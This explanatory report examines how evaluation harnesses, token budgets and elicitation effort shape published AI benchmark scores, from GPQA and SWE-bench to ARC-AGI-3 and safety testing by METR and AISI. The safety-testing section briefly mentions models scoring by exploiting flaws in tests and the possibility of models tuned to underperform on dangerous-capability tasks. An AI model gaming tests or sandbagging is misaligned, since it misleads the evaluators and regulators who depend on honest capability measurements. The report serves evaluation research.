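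### Eight developers' GPQA scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked how often it could reproduce developers' published scores for chatbots and reasoning models. It compared scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, with results from its own standardised runs. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model that it had tested itself. All scores are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

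| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2.0 and 3.2 points, and found no significant discrepancy for any model. It concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, as Google did for Gemini Ultra on MMLU.

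The statistical test could miss real differences, because a published score had to differ from Epoch's by about four to six points to count as significant. Most of that margin reflects the small number of questions, but Epoch and the developers used the same 198, so the choice of questions can't explain a difference between their scores. The sizes of the differences, all under three points, are better evidence than the test.

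Developers may report slightly higher scores than Epoch measures. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed. Of the other seven developers, six reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and the average difference for the seven was 1.1 points. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, at least six of the seven would be higher one time in 16, so this is suggestive at most.

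On its benchmarking hub, Epoch AI gives an example of a larger discrepancy. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, but Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%, with a margin of three points. Epoch attributes the difference to evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature (which controls how random a model's word choice is). That model was not in the comparison, which included only one model per developer.

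A broader project by SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, found more inflation, though its evidence is harder to trust. In its analysis, developers' scores averaged 5.0 points above independent ones, with no clear difference between American and Chinese companies. According to *How We Built This*, the project used scores available in March 2026, and only 15 benchmarks had enough data from both developers and independent sources. The project used a language model to match models and benchmarks across three databases, and its own audit found 27 problems with the method. *How We Built This* also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which contradicts the figure of 5.0.

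### Prompts matter little on GPQA, but harnesses matter a lot elsewhere

Developers have little to tune on GPQA Diamond, because the model receives one question with four options and returns a letter. An Epoch AI newsletter post on how benchmarks are run shows that evaluators still use different wording and temperatures. One popular program adds "Let's think step by step" and sets the temperature to 0. Another requires the answer in a fixed format on the last line and sets it to 0.5, and a third doesn't ask for reasoning and sets it to 1.0.

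Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, set to reason at length. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Epoch's explanation is that prompts usually have little effect on modern reasoning models when the test is this simple. Developers' GPQA scores would therefore be likely to agree closely with Epoch's even if the developers had tried several prompts.

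Many newer benchmarks need a harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries (Epoch calls it a scaffold). In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model gets a software project and a description of a bug. It has to find the relevant files, edit them and submit a fix that passes the project's tests. The harness determines how the model can open and edit files, what information it receives after each action and when it has to stop. A model that can't use the editing tool properly may fail a task even if it has diagnosed the bug correctly.

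The table shows some of the effects in Epoch's post, which include figures from developers. An API is the interface that an evaluator's program uses to send requests to a model.

| What changed | Benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature (gpt-oss) | GPQA Diamond | 74–80%, within the noise |
| API (OpenAI's figure) | SWE-bench Verified | up to 3% |
| Harness (GPT-5) | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11% |
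| Harness (Kimi K2 Thinking) | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15% |
| API (MiniMax's figure) | tau-bench (customer service) | 23 points |

Epoch concludes that the harness matters most of the choices made in setting up a benchmark. For open models, which many companies host, the choice of host can also have a large effect. Some hosts cut responses short or returned empty ones. One host never received gpt-oss's reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this test, so its results overstate the effect for an evaluator who would notice the errors and try again.

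DeepSeek's R1 illustrates the difference between the two kinds of benchmark. Its published GPQA score was within 0.2 points of Epoch's. For a later version of R1, DeepSeek reported 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a harness called Agentless. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives a score of 33% with Epoch's tools. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call those tools correctly, and each failure counted as an unsolved task. They also point out that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others. The 33% score was no better a measure of the model's coding ability than DeepSeek's 57.6%.

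### Epoch's re-run of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch later made a major upgrade to its harness, computing environments and token limits, which the changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* dates to 12 February 2026. Epoch then re-ran key models and found that their performance improved "significantly". The changelog doesn't give each model's old and new scores, and the three changes came together, so their separate effects are unknown.

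In the new harness, the model takes one action at a time, then receives the result and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. It can run shell commands and edit files with two tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch chose these tools because other developers often adopt them. That is a sensible choice for a shared harness, but it probably suits Claude and GPT models better than models trained with other tools.

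Epoch's scores apparently still differed from those that developers reported. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from Epoch's announcement, lists GPT-5.1 at 68% in Epoch's harness and 76.3% in OpenAI's report. If those figures are right, the 8.3-point gap is about three times the largest one in the GPQA comparison.

Evaluators also leave out different tasks, but this seems to matter much less. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. It found that leaving those 16 out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

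Even one company's settings can change between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* (2026), a post by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, lists changes Anthropic made. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks with a planning tool, and Claude 4 on all 500 without one. It averaged results over 25 attempts per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and over five for later models. The post treats all such scores as incomparable, which is too strict about the number of attempts, because averaging over more attempts makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it on average. Adding a tool or using majority voting can raise a score. OpenAI used majority voting over 64 answers per question for o1 on the AIME maths competition and over eight for o3.

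OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in the same month as Epoch's re-run. The company explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. Scores on this benchmark are therefore a poor measure of programming ability. Comparing one model's scores under two harnesses can still show the effect of the harness, because the model's training data is the same in both cases.

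### A reversed ranking on SWE-bench Pro

Developers have since moved to harder tests such as SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran it with one simple harness for every model, Terminus-2, which only gives the model a command line. To check this setup, it also ran the GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these scores, in per cent:

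| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | not run | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | not run | 51.6 |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points on the scores their developers report but trails it by 6.2 points in the shared harness. With 731 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 5 points if their results are treated as independent. Only Claude's lead exceeds that margin, but the two comparisons differ by 10.5 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

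The smaller models gain even more from Codex. GPT-5.4 nano scores 14.7 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the simpler harness, and its Codex score is higher than the full GPT-5.4's Terminus-2 score. A buyer who compared those two scores would think the smallest model in the family was better than the largest.

This evidence does not show that the developers' scores are inflated. With Codex, CAIS came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's figure for nano and within four points for the other two GPT models. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points lower than the one CAIS measured. The ranking can reverse even if both companies report their results accurately, because the developers' scores come from different setups and the shared harness appears to lower the GPT models' scores.

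## ARC-AGI-3 and its two published scores for one model

On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS found that one OpenAI model scored almost 15 points higher in OpenAI's own harness than in a simpler one. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, the difference for GPT-6 Astra was 37 points. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that built the benchmark, ran Astra in both harnesses on the same games and published both scores. Before that, all its official scores had come from one minimal setup, which OpenAI publicly objected to in July 2026.

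### The games and the scoring

ARC Prize, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Chollet also devised the ARC tests. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes a benchmark of 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player can learn a game only by trying things and watching what happens. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

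Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, which requires sending the games to the developers' servers. It keeps another 55 fully private games for its annual competition.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took, then

level score = (h / a)²

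The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. An AI that takes 100 actions on a level with a baseline of ten scores 1%, and an unfinished level scores zero. An AI that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, but no more than 100% on a whole game.

Later levels count for more, because level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an AI clears the first three of five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do. Each of those levels scores 25%, so the game scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%. If the AI had matched human efficiency on those levels, the game would score 40%.

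ARC-AGI-3 is scored much more harshly than an exam. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Frontier models scored below 1% at launch, which was too low to rank them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%. In the version of the technical report dated 20 April, Opus leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. ARC Prize made the human baseline more lenient between the two reports, which may explain the change. Clearing the tutorial level of one five-level game at human efficiency adds 0.12 points to the total, enough that it could have changed which model led.

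### The rule against custom harnesses

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same few sentences of instructions and no tools. The prompt began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In the same prompt, ARC Prize asked for an action and told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

Chollet and ARC Prize wanted to know whether a model could handle a new task on its own, as a person can when they arrive at the test centre without a briefing. A harness written for these games would add its designers' intelligence to the model's. Someone who has played the public games could even write the solutions into the harness. To show this, ARC Prize released one that replays recorded human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for custom systems, lists it at 95.3% on the public games.

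The main experimental evidence for the rule came from a harness that researchers at Duke University built while they had only three of the public games. The harness let the model run Python code to search the record of what it had seen and done. ARC Prize then tested the harness on the full public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it on a variant of the game TR87, but scored 0% both ways on another game, BP35.

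The two results show that the harness can help enormously with one game and not at all with another. ARC Prize concluded that a custom harness's performance on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't, and The Decoder likewise reported the result as 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But the researchers' three games were ls20, ft09 and vc33, so TR87, where the model scored 97.1% with the harness, was apparently unfamiliar to them too.

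The community leaderboard also suggests that some of the benefit carried over to other games. The same Duke researchers report 50.2% on the public set for a harness of this kind. Even if they had built it using only those three games and it had scored 100% on all three, it would have averaged about 43% on the other 22.

The stronger argument for the rule is that a custom harness can raise a score on this benchmark without making the model better at anything else. By the end of July 2026, three teams had reported scores of 99% or more on the public games, at costs from $400 to $2,986. ARC Prize doesn't verify those scores, and the teams could study all 25 games while building their systems. The results may reflect well on the teams, but they are weak evidence of how the underlying models would handle a new game.

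### GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July 2026

Models improved slowly under the minimal setup at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. Sol had solved a long-standing mathematical problem and finished a Pokémon game, so its low score puzzled OpenAI, which looked at how the harness handled the model's memory.

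Before each move, Sol writes private reasoning and then a reply with the action. The official harness carried over the moves and the brief notes in the replies, but discarded the private reasoning. If Sol works out on move 12 that a certain key rotates a bucket, but its reply contains only the move, it has to work that out again on move 13. With retained reasoning, the earlier thoughts stay in the conversation.

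OpenAI's other change was to replace rolling truncation with compaction. Under rolling truncation, the official harness deleted the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. One board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only about 42 boards would fit, and a single level of vc33 takes people about 50 moves. With compaction, OpenAI's system summarises the conversation when it gets too long, and the model continues from the summary.

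OpenAI tested the two settings together on the public games. These are all the scores available for Sol, in per cent:

| Games | Official harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| Semi-private | 7.8 | not published |

The fair comparison is along the top row, where the same model played the same games. With the two settings on, its score almost tripled and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published no score with only one setting on, so nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more.

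ARC Prize had also studied the models' failures, and OpenAI's finding casts doubt on part of that diagnosis. ARC Prize wrote that GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but failed to commit to it. In one game it identified that two objects mirrored each other, then moved between comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave like that. ARC Prize's analysis describes what happened in the games accurately enough, but it included no run in which GPT-5.5 kept its reasoning, so it can't show whether the failures came from the model or the harness.

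### Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% or 30.2%

OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points, from 13.3% in the official harness to 38.3%. Sol's 7.8% score also comes from the official harness, but on the semi-private games, so the 30.5-point gap between 7.8% and 38.3% includes a 5.5-point difference between the two sets of games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. This comparison has the same problem, because the 30.2% is an official score and ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private games. The 38.3% also comes from OpenAI's preferred settings, while the Claude score comes from the official setup. OpenAI's own post doesn't mention Opus 5.

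Sol's semi-private score with these settings would have been more useful, but it is missing from the table. If the settings had multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, well behind Opus 5. If they had added the same 25 points, it would have reached about 33%, ahead of Opus 5. Both are plausible, so the published scores don't show which model would have been ahead, even with this advantage for Sol.

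ARC Prize has also changed its description of the two sets of games. In the April technical report, it calls the public games intentionally easier for people and AI, which fits Sol's higher public score. In its *Official Testing Policy*, as it stood in November, it instead calls the public games harder and says to expect higher scores on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize gives no reason for the reversal. It may have relied on the results of newer models, but that is a guess. Readers therefore can't convert a public score into a semi-private one by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

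### Custom harnesses and general settings

OpenAI argued that the official harness tested Sol under conditions the company had not trained it for. Its models keep their reasoning during training and in ChatGPT and Codex, so the company recommended that evaluators turn both settings on. OpenAI gains from this argument, but it is a good one. A model that has learned to plan in private reasoning will write short replies, so a harness that saves only the replies will lose the plans.

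ARC Prize answered that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. According to The Decoder, it was unclear whether the setup treated the companies equally. ARC Prize may have used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's interface had. If so, a harness that looked identical would have favoured Claude.

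Chollet then clarified the original rule. ARC Prize would still exclude harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. It would accept general settings if the developer hadn't created them for ARC-AGI-3 and every user of the interface could turn them on. This rule excludes the Duke harness but allows retained reasoning and compaction, because neither setting contains information about the games.

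The distinction removes the worst problem, people writing game strategies into the software, but it has two weaknesses. First, a developer could try many general settings on the public games and report only the best combination. OpenAI did choose its two settings after studying Sol's failures on this benchmark, though they were a natural choice because it already used them in its products. Second, different companies offer different settings. Chollet acknowledged this "potential parity issue" and accepted it "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

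Some systems are also hard to classify. The community leaderboard requires every entry to be general purpose, and several of its high scorers are coding agents that could in principle do other work. ARC Prize adapted an existing agent program, OpenClaw, to play the games with memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% on the public set in May and cost $2,912 to run, so extra tools don't guarantee a high score. How a harness handles the model's memory seems to matter more than how many features it has, but this comparison can't prove it because the entries use different models.

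ARC Prize had expected some harness ideas to become ordinary features of commercial models. Its technical report cites the precedent of chain of thought, which OpenAI later built into o1. Retained reasoning and compaction are similar, because the Duke harness was also an attempt to manage a long game history. By July, a user could get a general version of that help by changing two settings.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

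When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two setups. The Standard harness is minimal and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, both on the semi-private games. Astra can reason for a shorter or longer time before each move, and ARC Prize ran all six levels of reasoning effort:

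| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Cost | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 | 61.5 |

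These results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's July test because ARC Prize ran the tests itself, on games that aren't public, and had nothing to gain from a high score for OpenAI. They also show that the elicitation gain for this model and benchmark varies with effort level. Changing the harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The headline gain of 37.2 points is the difference between the best scores in each column, which came from runs at different effort levels.

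Reasoning effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. The differences among the Provider Adapter scores are too small to interpret because ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the 99.9% score at high effort doesn't show that high effort works better than maximum effort.

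Astra's Standard score was, oddly, twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With no private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness saves, whereas on low effort it may do the same thinking in private and then lose it. This would fit OpenAI's account of what went wrong with Sol, but it remains a hypothesis because each setting was run only once.

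More reasoning usually made a run cheaper. A model that understands a game probably needs fewer moves, and each move is a paid request. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. All twelve runs cost far more than the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. ARC Prize apparently either made an exception for Astra or had not updated the policy to match its practice.

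ARC Prize also reports that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. That comparison covers only the 167 cases in which Astra solved a game at the same effort level in both harnesses, about a third of the 480 possible cases (80 public and semi-private games at six effort levels). These were probably the easier cases, because Astra had to solve the game in the Standard harness for a case to count.

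### The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%

The comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had published the same comparison in its launch coverage.

When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 54.9 points instead of 92.1, so about 40% of the advertised improvement came from changing the harness. The rest is still a very large improvement for one generation of models.

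Constantin's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with much the same settings, so the settings don't produce a near-perfect score by themselves. Astra's score depended on both its ability and a harness that preserved its reasoning. The two effects can't be separated neatly, because how much a model gains from keeping its reasoning depends on how good that reasoning is.

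The 54.9-point lead is a like-for-like comparison only if the Standard harness was the same for both models. ARC Prize's September description emphasises notes, but most likely it describes an existing feature more clearly, not a new memory feature added for Astra. The April prompt already told models that their whole reply would carry over, and OpenAI mentioned the "brief accompanying notes" in July. ARC Prize gives no date for introducing notes.

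### What the two harnesses measure

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness is for comparing models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter is for measuring how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI, an AI as adaptable as a person, should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness. It decided to report results from both harnesses from then on and to label each result with the harness used.

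In the terms used for prompts, the Standard result is S(M, P0). The Provider Adapter result is a high-elicitation score, though an unusual one, because nobody tuned the setup for these games. More specialised software may produce higher scores, although Astra has almost no room left to improve.

The Standard harness also tests how well a model takes notes. Astra was good at this, and invented a compact notation for the games, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a plan for moving coloured parts in a certain order. Taking good notes is a useful skill, but a model that plays well and writes poor notes will score badly, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the problem was its notes or its play.

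The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer of the two harnesses for comparisons with people, because human testers could remember their thinking from the previous move and did not have to rely on written notes. Under this harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize accepts this as human parity by its own measure of efficiency. It does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world situations.

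ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an early testing partner's harness that let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

With the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning that passes from one request to the next, so it can't check exactly what help the model receives. The Standard harness avoids this problem because everything the model carries forward is visible in its notes.

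### Later models

OpenAI's next version did slightly better in both harnesses. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores from ARC Prize's results of 4 December, which are in this table with GPT-6 Astra's earlier ones:

| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
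|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon gains 47.7 points from its adapter, compared with 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the problem OpenAI described in July was not limited to OpenAI's models. The three models with both scores rank in the same order with and without the adapter, but GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5 with it. The adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models.

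A reader who ignored the labels and took the highest number available for each model would put Gemini 16 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude leads by 31 points in the harness that both models used. How Claude would score with its own adapter is unknown. The July complaint that Claude's interface may already have kept information that OpenAI's discarded also applies to Claude's lead in the Standard column. ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral and publishes its code, so outsiders can check how it treats each company's models.

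## Tests for dangerous capabilities, where too little effort is the larger error

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower when the harness discarded its private reasoning. A similar mistake in a test of whether a model can break into a computer network could lead a developer or a government to treat a dangerous model as safe.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated cyber attack with 32 steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models finished the attack only when they had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could finish it.

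A safety evaluator wants to know what a model could do for anyone who gets hold of it. Attackers won't restrict themselves to the evaluator's prompt, so the evaluator wants the high-elicitation score, S(M, P\*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives three reasons for strong elicitation in its guidelines. Someone who steals a model or downloads an open one can retrain it. If a model is widely available, many users will try many approaches. And a developer could have adjusted a model to fail the particular test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide if the evaluator actively tries to raise the score.

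AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Overestimating a model causes problems too, such as needless restrictions or a delayed release. A developer can reverse those, but it can't recall a model whose weights are already public.

### Why a strong score is still a lower bound

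A model that completes a harmful task without cheating can do that task, but a failure shows only that the model failed with a particular setup and budget. Better prompts and more attempts make a failure stronger evidence that the model can't do the task, though somebody may still find a setup that works.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) accepts this argument. It cites an AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at 100 million. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as performance under one harness and budget, not as a ceiling.

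Evaluators can also run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. The reasoning is that a model that fails these tasks is unlikely to manage something harder and more dangerous. But Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper bound. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

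The lower-bound argument assumes that the successes are genuine. OpenAI's playbook describes how METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours. Evaluators who try hard to raise a score therefore have to check how the model achieved it.

### METR's 2024 guidelines

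METR's guidelines are an early attempt to specify how much effort is enough. Evaluators following them improve the setup on a development set of tasks and take the final result from a separate test set.

The evaluators start with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a command line, room for chain-of-thought reasoning and a way to manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or harness, they use the best one. Then they read the failed runs and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

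| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and accept what remains |

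For real failures, evaluators first have to make a good-faith effort on the development set. They repeat the cycle until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or the five most important.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, it makes sense to count a run as a success if it failed because of a refusal or a formatting error. A small amount of extra training could remove either obstacle, so neither is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. This scoring would be unacceptable on a leaderboard, where every model needs the same treatment.

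The types of failure are hard to tell apart. METR lists trouble using information from earlier in a task as a real failure. GPT-5.6 Sol might have seemed to have that weakness on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI almost tripled its score by changing two settings. The requirement for a way to manage long tasks might have caught the problem, though the official ARC harness did have a way, but a poor one.

METR's guidelines include checks on the evaluators themselves. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting. Rerunning or excluding runs should never lower the total, because that would suggest someone was trying to make the model look safe. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines,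 and calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

AISI published its protocol on 16 July 2025, according to its *Science of Evaluations* page. Its researchers had been using inconsistent methods that often didn't transfer between models or tasks, which made it hard to build on each other's results. The protocol is a checklist that treats elicitation as an experiment. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and then test whether a technique helps. The checklist also includes practical steps, such as fixing glaring failures and trying the full range of prompting techniques.

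To guard against tuning on the test tasks, the protocol requires researchers to avoid data leakage, which happens when information from the final test influences the setup. A later guide explains how to do this and refers readers to AISI's protocol for details. It is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a group whose members include the UK, the US and the EU. The guide recommends three sets with no tasks in common:

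- an exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished

The guide calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Preventing it means setting aside most of the tasks for tuning, so they no longer count towards the result. With 100 tasks, about 25 would remain for the final test, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. This split is only a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can set aside a much smaller share for tuning.

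AISI's researchers record techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments. In safety testing, failed attempts are also the evidence for concluding that a model can't do something. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether the evaluator tried two prompts or 200.

### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

Prompts and tools are only part of elicitation, because a model also needs enough tokens to finish the task. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much capability evaluations miss under the usual token limits. They ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also used earlier results from two cyber benchmarks, which covered a partly different set of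 models.

All six models ran in the same simple harness, which allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, compacted long histories and accepted up to 999 submissions. Each model attempted each task ten times. In half of these attempts, it received feedback on whether each submission was correct (or, for medical answers, the score), while in the other half it received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer.

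To show how the score changes with the budget, they calculated

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the best score in attempt i, κᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score, and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if κᵢ is within the budget t and 0 otherwise. An attempt that first succeeds after four million tokens adds nothing to the score at one million and counts fully at ten million. A single long run gives a score for every smaller budget. The method may understate scores at small budgets, though, because a model told it had only a million tokens might have worked faster.

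The table shows the average gain when the budget increases from the level typical of published evaluations to the largest one tested. Where typical budgets vary, the table uses the upper end of the range as the starting point.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
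| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are also the least certain. The reported spread around each is more than ten points, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right, and 8.3 points without it. The larger figure is realistic for an attacker who can test whether an exploit works, but less so for someone asking a question whose answer nobody can check.

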